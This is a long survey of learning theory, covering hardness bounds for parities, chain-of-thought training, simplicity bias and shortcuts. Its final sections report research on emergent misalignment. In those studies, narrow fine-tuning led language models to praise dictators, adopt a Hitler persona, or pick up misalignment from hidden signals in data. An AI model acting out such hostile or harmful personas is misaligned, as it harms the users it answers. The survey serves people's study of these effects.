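The proof uses symmetry to turn one target into many. The random starting weights have the same distribution in every direction, so a network that could learn μ could learn it equally well after the circles were rotated. Different rotations give a family of related targets, and the averaging argument for parities applies to that family provided that no single function correlates well with many of its members. Establishing that condition requires number theory. Harold Davenport proved in 1937 that μ has almost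 no correlation with any regular wave, and for remainders the condition follows from his theorem.

Earlier experiments by David Lowry-Duda fit this result. Transformers given remainders learned to tell with some accuracy whether μ(n) is zero, but predicted its value little better than guessing. Remainders help identify zeros because half of all even numbers are divisible by 4, but they give no comparable help in telling whether the number of prime factors is odd.

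The theorem may not apply to a learner with a different encoding, a network that distinguishes between rotations, or a different training method. Pozdnyakov points out that a transformer with learned representations of the digits, trained by ordinary SGD, already breaks the theorem's assumptions. Such a transformer is expected to fail too, but this has not been proved. The encoding can matter a great deal. For example, if the input listed a number's prime factors, the network would only have to count them.

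The Möbius function μ has long been a model of apparent randomness. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to saying that the sum of μ(1) to μ(N) grows hardly faster than √N, as it would for coin flips. Pozdnyakov's theorems don't depend on the hypothesis, although a generalised version of it would strengthen them.

### Limits on every efficient learner

These lower bounds need no unproved assumptions, but they apply only to particular methods, and another method may succeed where those fail, as Gaussian elimination does. To argue that no efficient algorithm can learn something, theorists start from a problem they believe is hard. In 1989 Kearns and Leslie Valiant used public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt a message but only the owner of a secret key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can encrypt random messages to create as many pairs of coded and original messages as they like. If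 a model trained on these pairs could learn to decrypt, the eavesdropper could read everyone's messages to the key's owner. Networks with only a few layers can compute the decryption functions of some of these systems, so if those systems are secure, no efficient training method can learn all networks of that depth.

Noisy parities are another common starting point. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, a set of 50 equations is entirely correct about once in 200 attempts, so repeated elimination still works, but for 500 equations the chance is about one in 10²³. Researchers generally assume that no algorithm can learn parity with noise in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The fastest classic method, by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, takes time 2^(O(n/log n)). The problem does not appear in any of the theoretical computer science titles in *OpenAI Math*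 (2026), a selection of the results that an OpenAI model produced by early October.

One widely used assumption did fall in October 2026. The problem 3-SAT asks whether one can choose values for n true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. The exponential time hypothesis states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for it needs time 2^(cn). OpenAI published a proof that this is false, and Anthropic published its own soon afterwards. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, the running time of OpenAI's algorithm for n variables and m conditions is

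(n + m)^O(1) · 2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

The exponent divided by n shrinks towards zero, though very slowly. The same algorithm disproves a stronger version of the hypothesis about conditions with more variables. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler refutation within a month.

The result doesn't change what computers can do in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the best version of the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store. The result also doesn't affect the bounds for parities and the Möbius function, because they don't rely on the hypothesis.

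Some theorems about training did rely on the hypothesis. In 2022 Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier showed that, if it holds, known brute-force methods for finding the best weights of a two-layer network are essentially optimal. The exponent in these methods' running time grows with the number of inputs. The hypothesis has since proved false, but the conclusion may still be true. Computational Complexity stresses that the failure of the hypothesis does not make its consequences false.

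Another 2026 result strengthened some hardness theorems. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists a Lean-checked proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to approximately solve certain systems of constraints. In 2011, Diakonikolas, O'Donnell and colleagues used the conjecture to study rules that classify an input by the sign of a polynomial of fixed degree. They showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find such a rule that fits 51% of the examples, even when one exists that fits 99%. That theorem now requires only that P ≠ NP, the standard belief that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. It applies to learners that must answer with a rule of the same form, so a network that represents its answer differently could still succeed.

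Recent work also challenges the cryptographic assumptions. Klivans and Sherstov showed in 2006 that certain small two-layer networks are hard to learn if it is hard to solve some problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Lattice problems also underlie learning with errors, a relative of noisy parity in which the equations use larger numbers and contain small errors. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) presents a derivation written by ChatGPT that adapts the method behind the 3-SAT algorithm to structured versions of this problem. The attack is faster than exponential search only for astronomically large inputs. It still takes more than polynomial time, so it would not contradict hardness theorems that only rule out polynomial-time learners.

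In early December 2026, Wang's *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* described a newly announced weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography and a separate quantum attack on structured lattices, which is also impractical at realistic sizes. By Wang's account, the elliptic-curve weakness does not affect RSA, one of the systems that Kearns and Valiant used. The quantum attack does not directly affect learners that run on ordinary computers.

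Theorists will need such assumptions until they settle whether P equals NP. If the two were equal, a computer could efficiently find a small circuit that fits a given set of examples. With enough examples, that circuit would probably also be right on new cases, by a counting argument like Chatterjee and Sudijono's. A proof that every efficient learner fails on some class of small networks would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP. The October results did not bring such a proof closer, and in December Computational Complexity advised readers not to expect AI to resolve the question soon.

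## How intermediate steps make hard functions learnable

A parity is hard to learn when the network has to find all the relevant bits at once. If the training data also contain running results, each new result depends on only two values that are already visible.

### A parity of four bits, one step at a time

Take inputs of 50 bits, written as +1 and −1, and let the label be the product of four secret bits, say x₃x₁₁x₂₀x₄₂. Suppose each training example also lists three running results:

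y₁ = x₃x₁₁, y₂ = y₁x₂₀, y₃ = y₂x₄₂

If the four bits are −1, +1, −1 and −1, the running products are −1, +1 and −1, and the last is the label. The earlier parity calculation gives the size of the signal in the gradient relative to the gradient of the output.

| Function to learn | It depends on | Candidates | Typical signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label, without steps | four of 50 values | 230,300 | 1/480 |
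| y₁ | two of 50 values | 1,225 | 1/35 |
| y₂ | two of 51 values | 1,275 | 1/36 |
| y₃ | two of 52 values | 1,326 | 1/36 |

Gradient descent can learn the function without running results when only four bits are relevant. With 32 relevant bits out of 64, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ candidates, and the signal is below one part in a billion. If the data also include 31 running results, no step has more than 4,371 candidates, and the signal is at least about 1/66. The function from input to label is the same in both cases, so how hard it is to learn depends partly on what else the data include.

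### Learning in a single gradient step

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn any such parity in one gradient step. They arrange the running results as a tree, in which pairs of relevant bits combine first and then pairs of results. During training, the network predicts each result from the correct earlier ones, a method called teacher forcing, and the loss includes the error on every step. The proof works as follows:

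1. At the start, the network averages all earlier values equally and passes the average through a fixed function φ, with φ(0) = −1 and φ(1) = φ(−1) = 1. If it averaged only two values a and b, its output would be φ((a + b)/2) = ab, which is the product it needs.
2. Near zero, φ(t) is about −1 + ct² for some constant c. The square of the average contains the product of every pair of earlier values, but only one of these products always matches the target. The gradient is therefore largest for the attention weights of that pair, at around 1/d² for d input bits.
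3. One large step raises those two weights far above the rest. The network then attends to the right pair and multiplies it.

The theorem requires somewhat more than d² examples, gradient errors slightly smaller than 1/d², weights that start at zero, and a suitable step size. It also assumes a design that supplies φ and bases attention on position alone. This design already determines how to combine two values, so the network only has to learn which two to combine.

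Kim and Suzuki also trained such networks on 64-bit inputs with up to 32 relevant bits. The network did no better than guessing without steps, but it solved the task with teacher forcing. They then had the network build on its own steps during training, while still comparing each step with the correct result. Early mistakes spread to later steps, and the final answer never improved. The network succeeded in this setup once they added a filter that blanks out later steps until the earlier ones carry information.

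*Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared supervised training with reinforcement learning on parity and two simpler functions, AND and OR. In reinforcement learning, the network samples its own steps and training makes rewarded ones more likely. When each step was rewarded separately, the network learned the whole chain in one update. Supervised training without teacher forcing needed one update for each level of the tree.

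The difference comes from how each method treats a step that follows a mistake. Suppose the network writes −1 for y₁ when the correct value is +1. Reinforcement learning then rewards −x₂₀ as the next step, because it follows from what the network wrote. The supervised target is still x₂₀, which doesn't follow from what the network wrote, so supervised training provides no useful signal about y₂ until y₁ is right. Teacher forcing removes this problem, and supervised training then also learns all the steps together. If reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, the gradient again contains almost no information about which bits matter. Rewarding every step requires something that can check every step, so this form of reinforcement learning still depends on a teacher.

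### The globality barrier

For less artificial tasks, it may be unclear whether a network needs intermediate steps. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure called the globality degree, which is the smallest number of input tokens (the units a transformer reads) that give usable information about the answer when combined with a count of how often each token occurs in the input. A parity of k bits has degree k if k is at most half the input length, because any k − 1 of the bits leave both answers equally likely.

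Their main example is a list of 2n links that form either one loop or two loops of equal length. The model must decide whether two given points are connected. Any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the degree is at least n. A transformer with 10 million weights failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps once n reached 7. On ordinary random graphs, a transformer soon passed 80% accuracy, but the researchers found evidence that it used shortcuts, such as counting the links at each point.

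Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer trained from random weights can efficiently learn to beat guessing if and only if the degree stays bounded as inputs grow. They proved that efficient learning fails when the degree is unbounded, but only for one variant of the loop task, with gradient descent on the whole distribution. The degree is a well-motivated guide to what transformers can learn, though the general conjecture is not yet proven.

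A network that can produce intermediate tokens still cannot learn the same variant if training gives no guidance on what those tokens should be. Supervised steps help by lowering the degree. For a parity, running products lower it from k to 2. For the loops, steps that follow the links from one point until they reach the other point or return to the start lower it to 3. Transformers learned the task easily with these steps, although extending them to longer paths required a further change in design.

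### Removing the steps after training

A transformer with suitable weights can compute parity without writing out intermediate steps, whereas inherently sequential problems require them. A network might therefore use the steps during training and later compute parity without them, a process called internalisation.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, proved that this works for a transformer with log₂ k layers, where k is the number of relevant bits. At first the training data show the whole tree of results. At each later stage, blanks replace the lowest level still visible, and one more layer learns to compute the hidden level. With 16 relevant bits, the blanks cover 8 results, then 12, then 14. In an experiment with 30 input bits, the final network computed the parity with 100% accuracy, and each layer attended to the correct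 pairs. The network's design contributed heavily to this result, because fixed gates assign each layer to one level of the tree. The blanks also remain in the input as working space.

In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result for a single layer, with the steps removed one at a time. Their network adds up the bits that its weights select, and a fixed function turns an odd total into 1 and an even one into 0. The first running result is one relevant bit. Once it is removed from the data, the network has to predict the second result from the input alone, but it has only one more bit to find. Each removal adds another bit to the sum, until the network computes the full parity correctly for every input.

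Tsilivis and colleagues also trained more standard transformers to add as many as 25 numbers with a fixed modulus. Training on final answers alone failed, but gradually removing the steps often produced a network that answered directly. Even one layer could be enough, and extra width helped more than extra depth, so a network does not need a layer for every step it stops writing. Accuracy on inputs from a different distribution fell as more steps were removed. The researchers attribute the contrast with their theorem mainly to the theorem's fixed odd-or-even function, since an ordinary network has to learn its own version and may learn a shortcut instead.

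The gradual schedule is not always necessary. In another experiment, a small network had to learn the parity of 12 out of 25 bits, with a tenth of the labels wrong. It failed when trained on labels alone but succeeded when trained on a single mixture of examples that included different numbers of running results. After training, it could answer without any running results.

### When correct solutions do not help

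Correct worked solutions to the same problem can differ in order or method. Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, proved that mixing such solutions can make learning hard again. They study rules that write one bit at a time, each determined by whether a weighted sum of the preceding bits reaches zero. Solutions from one source make such a rule easy to learn because every step is an example of the same simple function. If solutions come from several sources at random and nobody separates them by source, no efficient algorithm can reliably do much better than guessing. The proof assumes either that certain lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers or that a certain kind of pseudorandom generator exists.

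Two sources of solutions can make the intermediate steps useless to the learner if each source solves different problems, even when every solution is labeled with its source. In the proof's construction, one source writes uninformative steps whenever the answer is 0, and the other does so whenever the answer is 1. The first source solves exactly the problems whose answer is 0, and the second solves the rest. However many correct solutions the learner receives, it learns only the final answers from them.

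This is a worst case, and the information in real sources is unlikely to be so well hidden. For the random mixture, a fairly small set of solutions from one source makes learning efficient again. A learner can also succeed by requesting solutions in rounds, with one source per round. Developers already do related work when they prepare data. NuminaMath, for instance, combines solutions from school exercises, competitions and online forums, rewritten in a uniform format.

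### Labels as intermediate steps

Training data can also provide intermediate results as extra labels on each example instead of as text before the answer. In *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, Daniely (2026) assumes that the labels form a hierarchy. Each label on the lowest level is the sign of a low-degree polynomial of the input, and each higher label is the sign of a low-degree polynomial of lower-level labels. For a photograph, the labels might run from "curved line" to "wheel" to "car". The algorithm is not given the level of each label.

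Daniely proved that SGD can learn every label in such a hierarchy with polynomially many examples and steps. The network is residual, so each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output. The first layer learns the lowest labels. Several more layers then push those predictions close to +1 or −1, because a rule that works on exact labels can fail on approximate ones. The next layer can then learn the second level, and so on. Each stage adjusts only a linear map on top of fixed random features, so its loss is convex and every local minimum is a global one.

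The number of levels can grow polynomially with the size of the problem. According to Daniely, earlier theorems of this kind covered only functions that circuits of logarithmic depth can compute. The new theorem covers any circuit of polynomial size if the output of every gate is a label. Gradient descent could even learn a decryption function this way, but the labels would have to reveal the intermediate values that cryptographers keep secret.

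Daniely argues that people supply such labels without intending to. He models the brain as a circuit that nobody can fully describe, though a person can still name relevant features. He treats each label as a majority vote among randomly chosen neurons at one depth. With k neurons per vote, d neurons at each depth and N possible inputs, somewhat more than k²d log N labels per depth almost certainly form a learnable hierarchy, even though no label corresponds to a single neuron. He suggests that people who wrote and captioned the internet produced countless labels, from very simple to very complex, and that large language models succeeded largely because of this structure.

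The theorem makes the core of this argument precise, but it is much less certain that the argument holds for real text. People do not choose their words by sampling neurons at random, and mental processes that nobody can describe could leave gaps in the hierarchy. Daniely lists testing for such hierarchies in real data as future work. The theorem also requires every example to come with all the labels that apply to it, whereas a photograph labeled "dog" is rarely also labeled "animal", "fur" and "curved line". Other efficient algorithms can learn these hierarchies from one label per example, but it is an open problem whether gradient descent on a neural network can. The proof also covers only networks trained one layer at a time with an unusual loss, while engineers normally train all layers together.

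### Hierarchies without intermediate labels

Some hierarchies can be learned from the final label alone, without labels for the intermediate steps. In a random hierarchy model, a label expands into a few symbols, each symbol expands into a few more, and the last level is the input. With two symbols per expansion and three levels, the input has eight symbols. Each symbol has m possible expansions, and no two symbols share one. In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved that a deep convolutional network trained only on pairs of inputs and labels can learn to recover the label from the input.

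The number of examples it needs grows roughly as m to the power of the number of levels. Researchers have conjectured that for shallow networks the exponent is the length of the input instead. In the example above, with m = 4, three levels and an input of length 8, the two estimates are 4³ = 64 and 4⁸ = 65,536 examples, before constant factors.

The network succeeds because two pairs of input symbols that come from the same hidden symbol are equally good evidence for each label. The first layer can therefore learn to represent them alike, which turns eight inputs into four, and the next layer repeats the process. Ren and colleagues give three conditions for this approach to work: the answer must correlate with the low-level parts, each layer must receive a clean enough signal to avoid fitting accidental patterns, and the useful features must be distinguishable.

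A parity also has a tree structure but fails the first condition. So hierarchical structure is not enough for gradient descent to learn a function unless the parts are correlated with the answer or appear separately in the data. This theorem, too, assumes that the layers are trained one after another, and it requires an architecture that matches the branching of the tree.

### Steps that no teacher has written

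Search can sometimes supply the missing guidance. Tsilivis and colleagues cite Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program and Google's AlphaGo Zero as examples. A slow search finds better moves than the system would choose immediately, and training then teaches the system to choose those moves without searching. The rules determine who wins, so nobody has to annotate the moves.

Reinforcement learning can also start from steps that a pretrained model happens to produce. *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that can carry out each step but chooses at random which one to take. If the model has about 50 options at each of four steps and must also stop at the right point, it finds the correct chain roughly once in 50⁵, or 312 million, attempts, so it would almost never receive a reward for a correct final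 answer. But a model that has mastered the first three steps needs only about 50 attempts to find the fourth.

Bu and colleagues proved that a suitable curriculum (a planned sequence of tasks) reduces the number of samples needed from exponential to polynomial in the length of the chain. The tasks can require gradually longer chains, or the model can complete a correct partial solution that gets shorter at each stage. The first curriculum needs easier problems whose solutions are the opening steps of the harder one, and the second needs a source of correct partial solutions. School mathematics has many easier problems with checkable answers, but for a secret parity, only someone who already knew the relevant bits could write such problems.

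## Which rule a network learns when several fit the data

Worked steps and easier tasks can help a network find a rule it would otherwise miss. In many problems, though, several rules fit the training data and gradient descent could reach any of them, as with the four functions that fit the six three-bit strings. The outcome then depends largely on which pattern the network learns fastest. Once one pattern accounts for the labels, the network has little error left to reduce by learning another.

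### Why smooth patterns come first

One can calculate the speed of learning if the weights move so little that the output stays nearly linear in them, as happens in some very wide networks. As in Domingos's theorem, let g measure how similarly two outputs depend on the weights. In this linearised setting g stays fixed throughout training. Take half the sum of squared errors as the loss. If the errors on two examples are r₁ and r₂, one step of gradient descent turns them into

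r₁ − η(g₁₁r₁ + g₁₂r₂) and r₂ − η(g₁₂r₁ + g₂₂r₂)

Suppose the two inputs are very similar, so that g₁₁ = g₂₂ = 0.505 and g₁₂ = 0.495, and let η be 0.1. If the errors are equal, each step multiplies both by 1 − 0.1 × (0.505 + 0.495) = 0.9. If they are equal and opposite, the factor is 1 − 0.1 × (0.505 − 0.495) = 0.999. Any pair of errors is the sum of an equal part and an opposite part, which shrink independently at rates that differ a hundredfold. With targets of 3 and 1 and a network that starts at 0, the outputs develop like this:

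| Steps | Output with target 3 | Output with target 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1.82 | 1.78 |
| 100 | 2.10 | 1.90 |
| 2,300 | 2.90 | 1.10 |

The network learns the average of the two targets within about a hundred steps but needs thousands to learn the difference. With more examples, the error has more patterns, one for each eigenvector of the table of g values. Each step multiplies a pattern with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. Patterns that change slowly between neighbouring inputs usually have larger eigenvalues than patterns that alternate rapidly. Networks therefore tend to fit the low-frequency parts of a function first, a tendency that Nasim Rahaman and colleagues called spectral bias in 2019.

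Most real networks change g as they learn, so the calculation predicts the order of learning better than the timing. Experiments show a similar order. Nakkiran and colleagues found in 2019 that networks trained by SGD first learn a roughly linear function, then add more complex ones while keeping the linear part to the end of training (cited in Paren, 2026, *Sometimes less is more*). Networks also learn the single-bit term of a staircase function before the longer products.

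### Sensitivity to single changes

Average sensitivity is a useful measure of simplicity for functions of bits. It is the number of single-bit changes that alter the output, averaged over all inputs. In the three-bit example, "the third bit" has a sensitivity of 1. The two rules that give a constant output, 0 or 1, when the first two bits are both 1 have a sensitivity of 1.25, and the rule that reverses the third bit in that case has a sensitivity of 2. The parity of n bits has the highest possible sensitivity, n, because every single-bit change alters the output.

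Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain why transformers favour functions with low sensitivity. Attention averages over positions, so changing one bit in a long input of n bits typically shifts the result by only about 1/n. To flip its answer on such a small shift, the network needs large weights or a strong boost from layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales the values at each position to a fixed spread. Hahn and Rofin proved that when a transformer computes a function as sensitive as parity on long enough inputs, even tiny random changes to its weights alter the output substantially. The weights that compute such a function are therefore isolated points that training can easily miss.

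One experiment trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 ten-bit strings, labelled by a random function. Across all 1,024 strings, the transformers computed functions that were less sensitive than the original, and smaller training sets led to lower sensitivity. Writing out intermediate steps removes the difficulty with parity because each step has low sensitivity. The theorem concerns very long inputs and the shape of the loss, not the course of training.

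Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, connect this bias with the amount of data needed. They write a function as a sum of parities. Its degree is the number of bits in each parity, and its sparsity is the number of parities in the sum. One of the two main terms in their bound on the error for new inputs grows with the sparsity times the cube of the degree, so doubling the degree multiplies that term by about eight. In small transformers trained on 8,192 examples, the gap between training and test error also grew more than in proportion to the degree.

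The bound assumes that training finds weights no larger, and a loss no more sharply curved, than those of a network the researchers built by hand. Their trained networks met this condition with a margin of about a hundredfold. But the assumption has not been proved for SGD, and the tighter version of the bound also relies on a measured value rather than a proved one. For ten parities of two bits each, that version gives a meaningful guarantee with 8,192 examples, while the fully proved version needs about two billion.

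### Shortcuts

A preference for patterns that are quick to learn can cause errors when such a pattern only happens to accompany the right answer. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, one feature equals 10y and another equals y. Either feature alone predicts the label perfectly. In a linear model that starts from zero, the gradient for the first weight is always ten times the gradient for the second, so training ends with weights of 10/101 and 1/101. The first feature then supplies 99% of the output. If the two features later have opposite signs but keep their sizes, the output always takes the sign of the first, even if only the second still predicts the label.

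Harshay Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that deep networks' bias toward simple features can be extreme. In one of their datasets, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, and either half was enough to determine the label. The networks used only the digit. According to Paren's summary of the study, the bias can harm generalisation even when the simple feature is the less predictive one, and common remedies such as combining several networks did little to help.

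The standard demonstration with natural images, also from 2020, uses photographs of birds. Most waterbirds in the training set appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land, so a classifier can score well by using the background and then fail on a waterbird on land. Robert Geirhos and colleagues had earlier found that image classifiers trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape. These studies left open how much easier to learn a shortcut must be before a network learns it instead of the intended rule.

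### Noisy inputs and hidden parities

Errors in the input can make a wrong rule predict the label better than the right one. Suppose the label is 1 only if three bits are all 1, but each bit flips with probability 1/4 before it reaches the network. When the network receives 111, the original bits were 111 with probability (3/4)³, or about 42%, so 0 is the better guess even then. Always answering 0 is wrong 12.5% of the time, while applying the true rule to the corrupted bits is wrong about 14.5% of the time.

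Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, trained transformers on noisy inputs and tested them on clean ones. The transformers often learned parities of a few bits and majority votes among an odd number of bits, which remain the best predictors even when the inputs are noisy. They generally failed to learn random functions of five to eight relevant bits (3,200 were tested), although their accuracy on new noisy examples was close to the best possible. In those cases, a function other than the true one often has a lower loss on the noisy data, so a different inductive bias might not be enough for the network to learn the true function.

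To isolate the bias, Peters and colleagues built a case in which the true function and a much less sensitive one predict the noisy labels about equally well. The transformers learned the less sensitive function. LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads its input one item at a time, also failed to learn the true function, but because they memorised the training examples. The noise rates were high and the flips were independent, so it's unclear how much of this applies to ordinary text with typing errors.

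In October 2026, Paren compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are layered networks without attention. The label was the parity of half of the d input bits, sometimes reversed at random. The transformers handled wrong labels better, while the MLPs were better at learning large parities and improved more with extra data. At d = 16, both kinds of network reliably learned the parity from 8,000 correctly labelled examples, about an eighth of all 16-bit strings. With 80,000 examples and the same 10,000 training steps, the MLP learned the parity at d = 22, but the transformer got worse, and its test accuracy at d = 18 fell from 76% to 50%.

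The larger, more varied training set slowed the transformer's learning but did not make the right rule harder to identify. The transformer could not fit even the training set in the time allowed. When Paren gave it ten times as many steps, it reached 100%.

In another of Paren's experiments, the inputs contained one parity that always matched the label and five easier ones that matched it only 60% of the time. MLPs and transformers trained on 8,000 examples fitted almost every training label, but they usually failed to use the perfect parity when it involved ten or more input bits. An endless supply of new examples helped the MLPs but often made the transformers worse. The transformers also had about 35 times as many weights and a different learning rate and regularisation, so the results do not isolate the effect of attention.

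### How the amount of data decides

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a formula for when a shortcut wins. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The description has two parts, the bits needed to specify a rule and the bits needed to correct its errors:

total cost = L(rule) + Σ −log₂ p(correct label)

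Here p is the probability that the rule gives to the correct label of each example. The first part is fixed, while the second grows with the number of examples N. A rule that gives its predicted label a probability of 90% and is right 90% of the time needs an average of 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits per example.

Three hypothetical rules classify photos of birds as waterbirds or land birds. The first uses the background, takes 100 bits to describe, and matches 90% of the training labels. The second uses the bird's shape, takes 1,000 bits, and matches 99% of the labels, because a few are wrong. The third uses shape and also recognises photographers' watermarks to predict which birds each photographer tends to mislabel. It takes 5,000 bits and matches 99.9% of the labels.

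| Examples | Background | Shape | Shape and watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **569** | 1,081 | 5,011 |
| 10,000 | 4,790 | **1,808** | 5,114 |
| 100,000 | 47,000 | 9,079 | **6,141** |

The figures are total description lengths in bits, with the lowest in bold. Shape takes 900 bits more to describe than the background but saves 0.388 bits per example, so its total is lower from about 2,300 examples. If more varied photographs reduced the accuracy of the background to 80%, shape would have the lower total from about 1,400. From around 58,000 examples the watermarks have the lowest total, and the network would then fail on pictures by new photographers. On this account, more data first protects against shortcuts but later leads the network to rely on complicated cues that are just as unreliable.

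Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to classify handwritten digits as below or above 5. Colour was the easy cue and a set of small watermarks was the complicated one. They varied the cues' reliability and complexity, and compared the training-set size at which the formula predicts a switch with the size at which trained networks relied more on the new cue. The two sizes had a correlation of 0.976, but the networks changed over gradually, while the formula predicts a sudden switch.

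The researchers estimated how much information it takes to describe a rule by training networks on data in which only one cue was informative and adding up the extra loss before the networks learned it. A simple rule is therefore one that this kind of network learns from few examples. This estimate makes the formula usable, but the theory then predicts how cues compete from how quickly networks learn each cue alone, and does not explain why networks learn some cues faster than others. The cues in the test were also cleanly separable, unlike most features of natural images.

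### Broad lessons from narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model raises the same question on a larger scale, because a few thousand examples on one topic are compatible with almost any behaviour on other topics. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws without mentioning them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers, such as praise for dictators, to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

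*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% across 48 questions that Betley's team had registered in advance. Secure code did not have this effect. The same flawed code mostly did not have it either when the user requested the code for a security course, so the flaws alone cannot explain the result.

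Later work found similar spread from other kinds of training. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, report that removing a model's habit of refusing requests in one domain can cause misalignment in others. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes models that became misaligned after training on number sequences written by a misaligned model, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with sinister associations.

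The effect can occur without harmful training data. In a study of what they call weird generalization, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for bird species. It then answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for instance by citing the electrical telegraph as a recent invention. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts, such as a taste for Wagner, that together fit Adolf Hitler, and the model took on his persona.

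The rate of emergent misalignment depends heavily on the model, the training data and the test. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and insecure code. Only two of them, both with more than 200 billion weights, became clearly more misaligned after training on the insecure code in both runs. But *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect in models with half a billion weights after training on cleaner sets of harmful examples, so large size is not a general requirement. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), measured rates also shift substantially when a different model judges the same answers, and training on insecure code leads to different misbehaviour than training on bad advice does.

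### Why the general lesson wins

A model trained to give bad medical advice could learn the narrow rule "give bad advice about medicine" or the general rule "give bad advice". Anna Soligo and colleagues got a model to learn the narrow rule only by adding a penalty for changing its predictions outside the training domain. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises the argument that the general rule is more stable, reaches a lower loss and has more influence on the model's predictions on pretraining text.

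Compression may explain this. The narrow rule needs an extra condition, like the odd rules in the three-bit example, while the broad rule can reuse the representation of careless or malicious speakers that the model learned in pretraining. Marty and colleagues argue that pretraining can shorten the description of a complex rule in this way, although they did not test the idea on language models.

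Nadaf looked for such a representation in a model with 14 billion weights that had not yet had any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model identical answers after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as careful, and recorded how its internal values differed. The differences for four unrelated topics lay largely in the same few directions. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

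This is strong evidence that the behaviour depends on a shared internal feature in that model. The evidence about what the model infers from the training data is weaker. The first training step on insecure code shifted the model slightly more towards misaligned answers than the first step on the same code labelled as educational. But after full training, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned with insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% with the educational version, so Betley's contrast did not reappear.

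Fine-tuning might also just wear away earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models better aligned at the start deteriorated more, which fits this explanation, but a loss of safety training would not explain a shift to nineteenth-century answers. The starting weights also affect the result less predictably. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that the same insecure-code training made some checkpoints from one pretraining run more misaligned and others slightly safer.

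### Changing the preference

Designers can push a network towards simpler or more complex functions, but they cannot easily tell which direction to choose if they do not know the right rule. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measure how sharply a network's output bends along straight lines between data points, and add a penalty for bending to the loss. This improved generalisation in image and text classification and in reinforcement learning. Peters and colleagues pushed in the opposite direction in their two-function case by rewarding sensitivity, and their transformers then found the true function. This worked only when the strength of the reward was within a narrow range, and it did not help when the wrong function predicted the noisy labels much better.

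Ordinary training settings also affect which rule a network learns. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained the same image classifier on CIFAR-10 from random weights of different sizes. With SGD and a low learning rate, every version fitted at least 99.5% of the training labels, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% with small starting weights to 58.6% with large ones. Training for 5,000 passes through the data barely narrowed the gap. Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, reduced it to about four percentage points, and well-tuned SGD with a higher learning rate and weight decay removed it.

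Such settings have been less effective against emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice with 29 different learning-rate schedules. None gave clearly better behaviour on other topics at an equal or lower training loss. Schreiber and Goldstein had better results by stopping training early. In five of seven affected runs, they found a point at which the model had learned at least 90% of the insecure-coding skill but was not yet significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. The findings are compatible because the loss can keep falling after a model has mostly learned the task, and early stopping gives up that further reduction.

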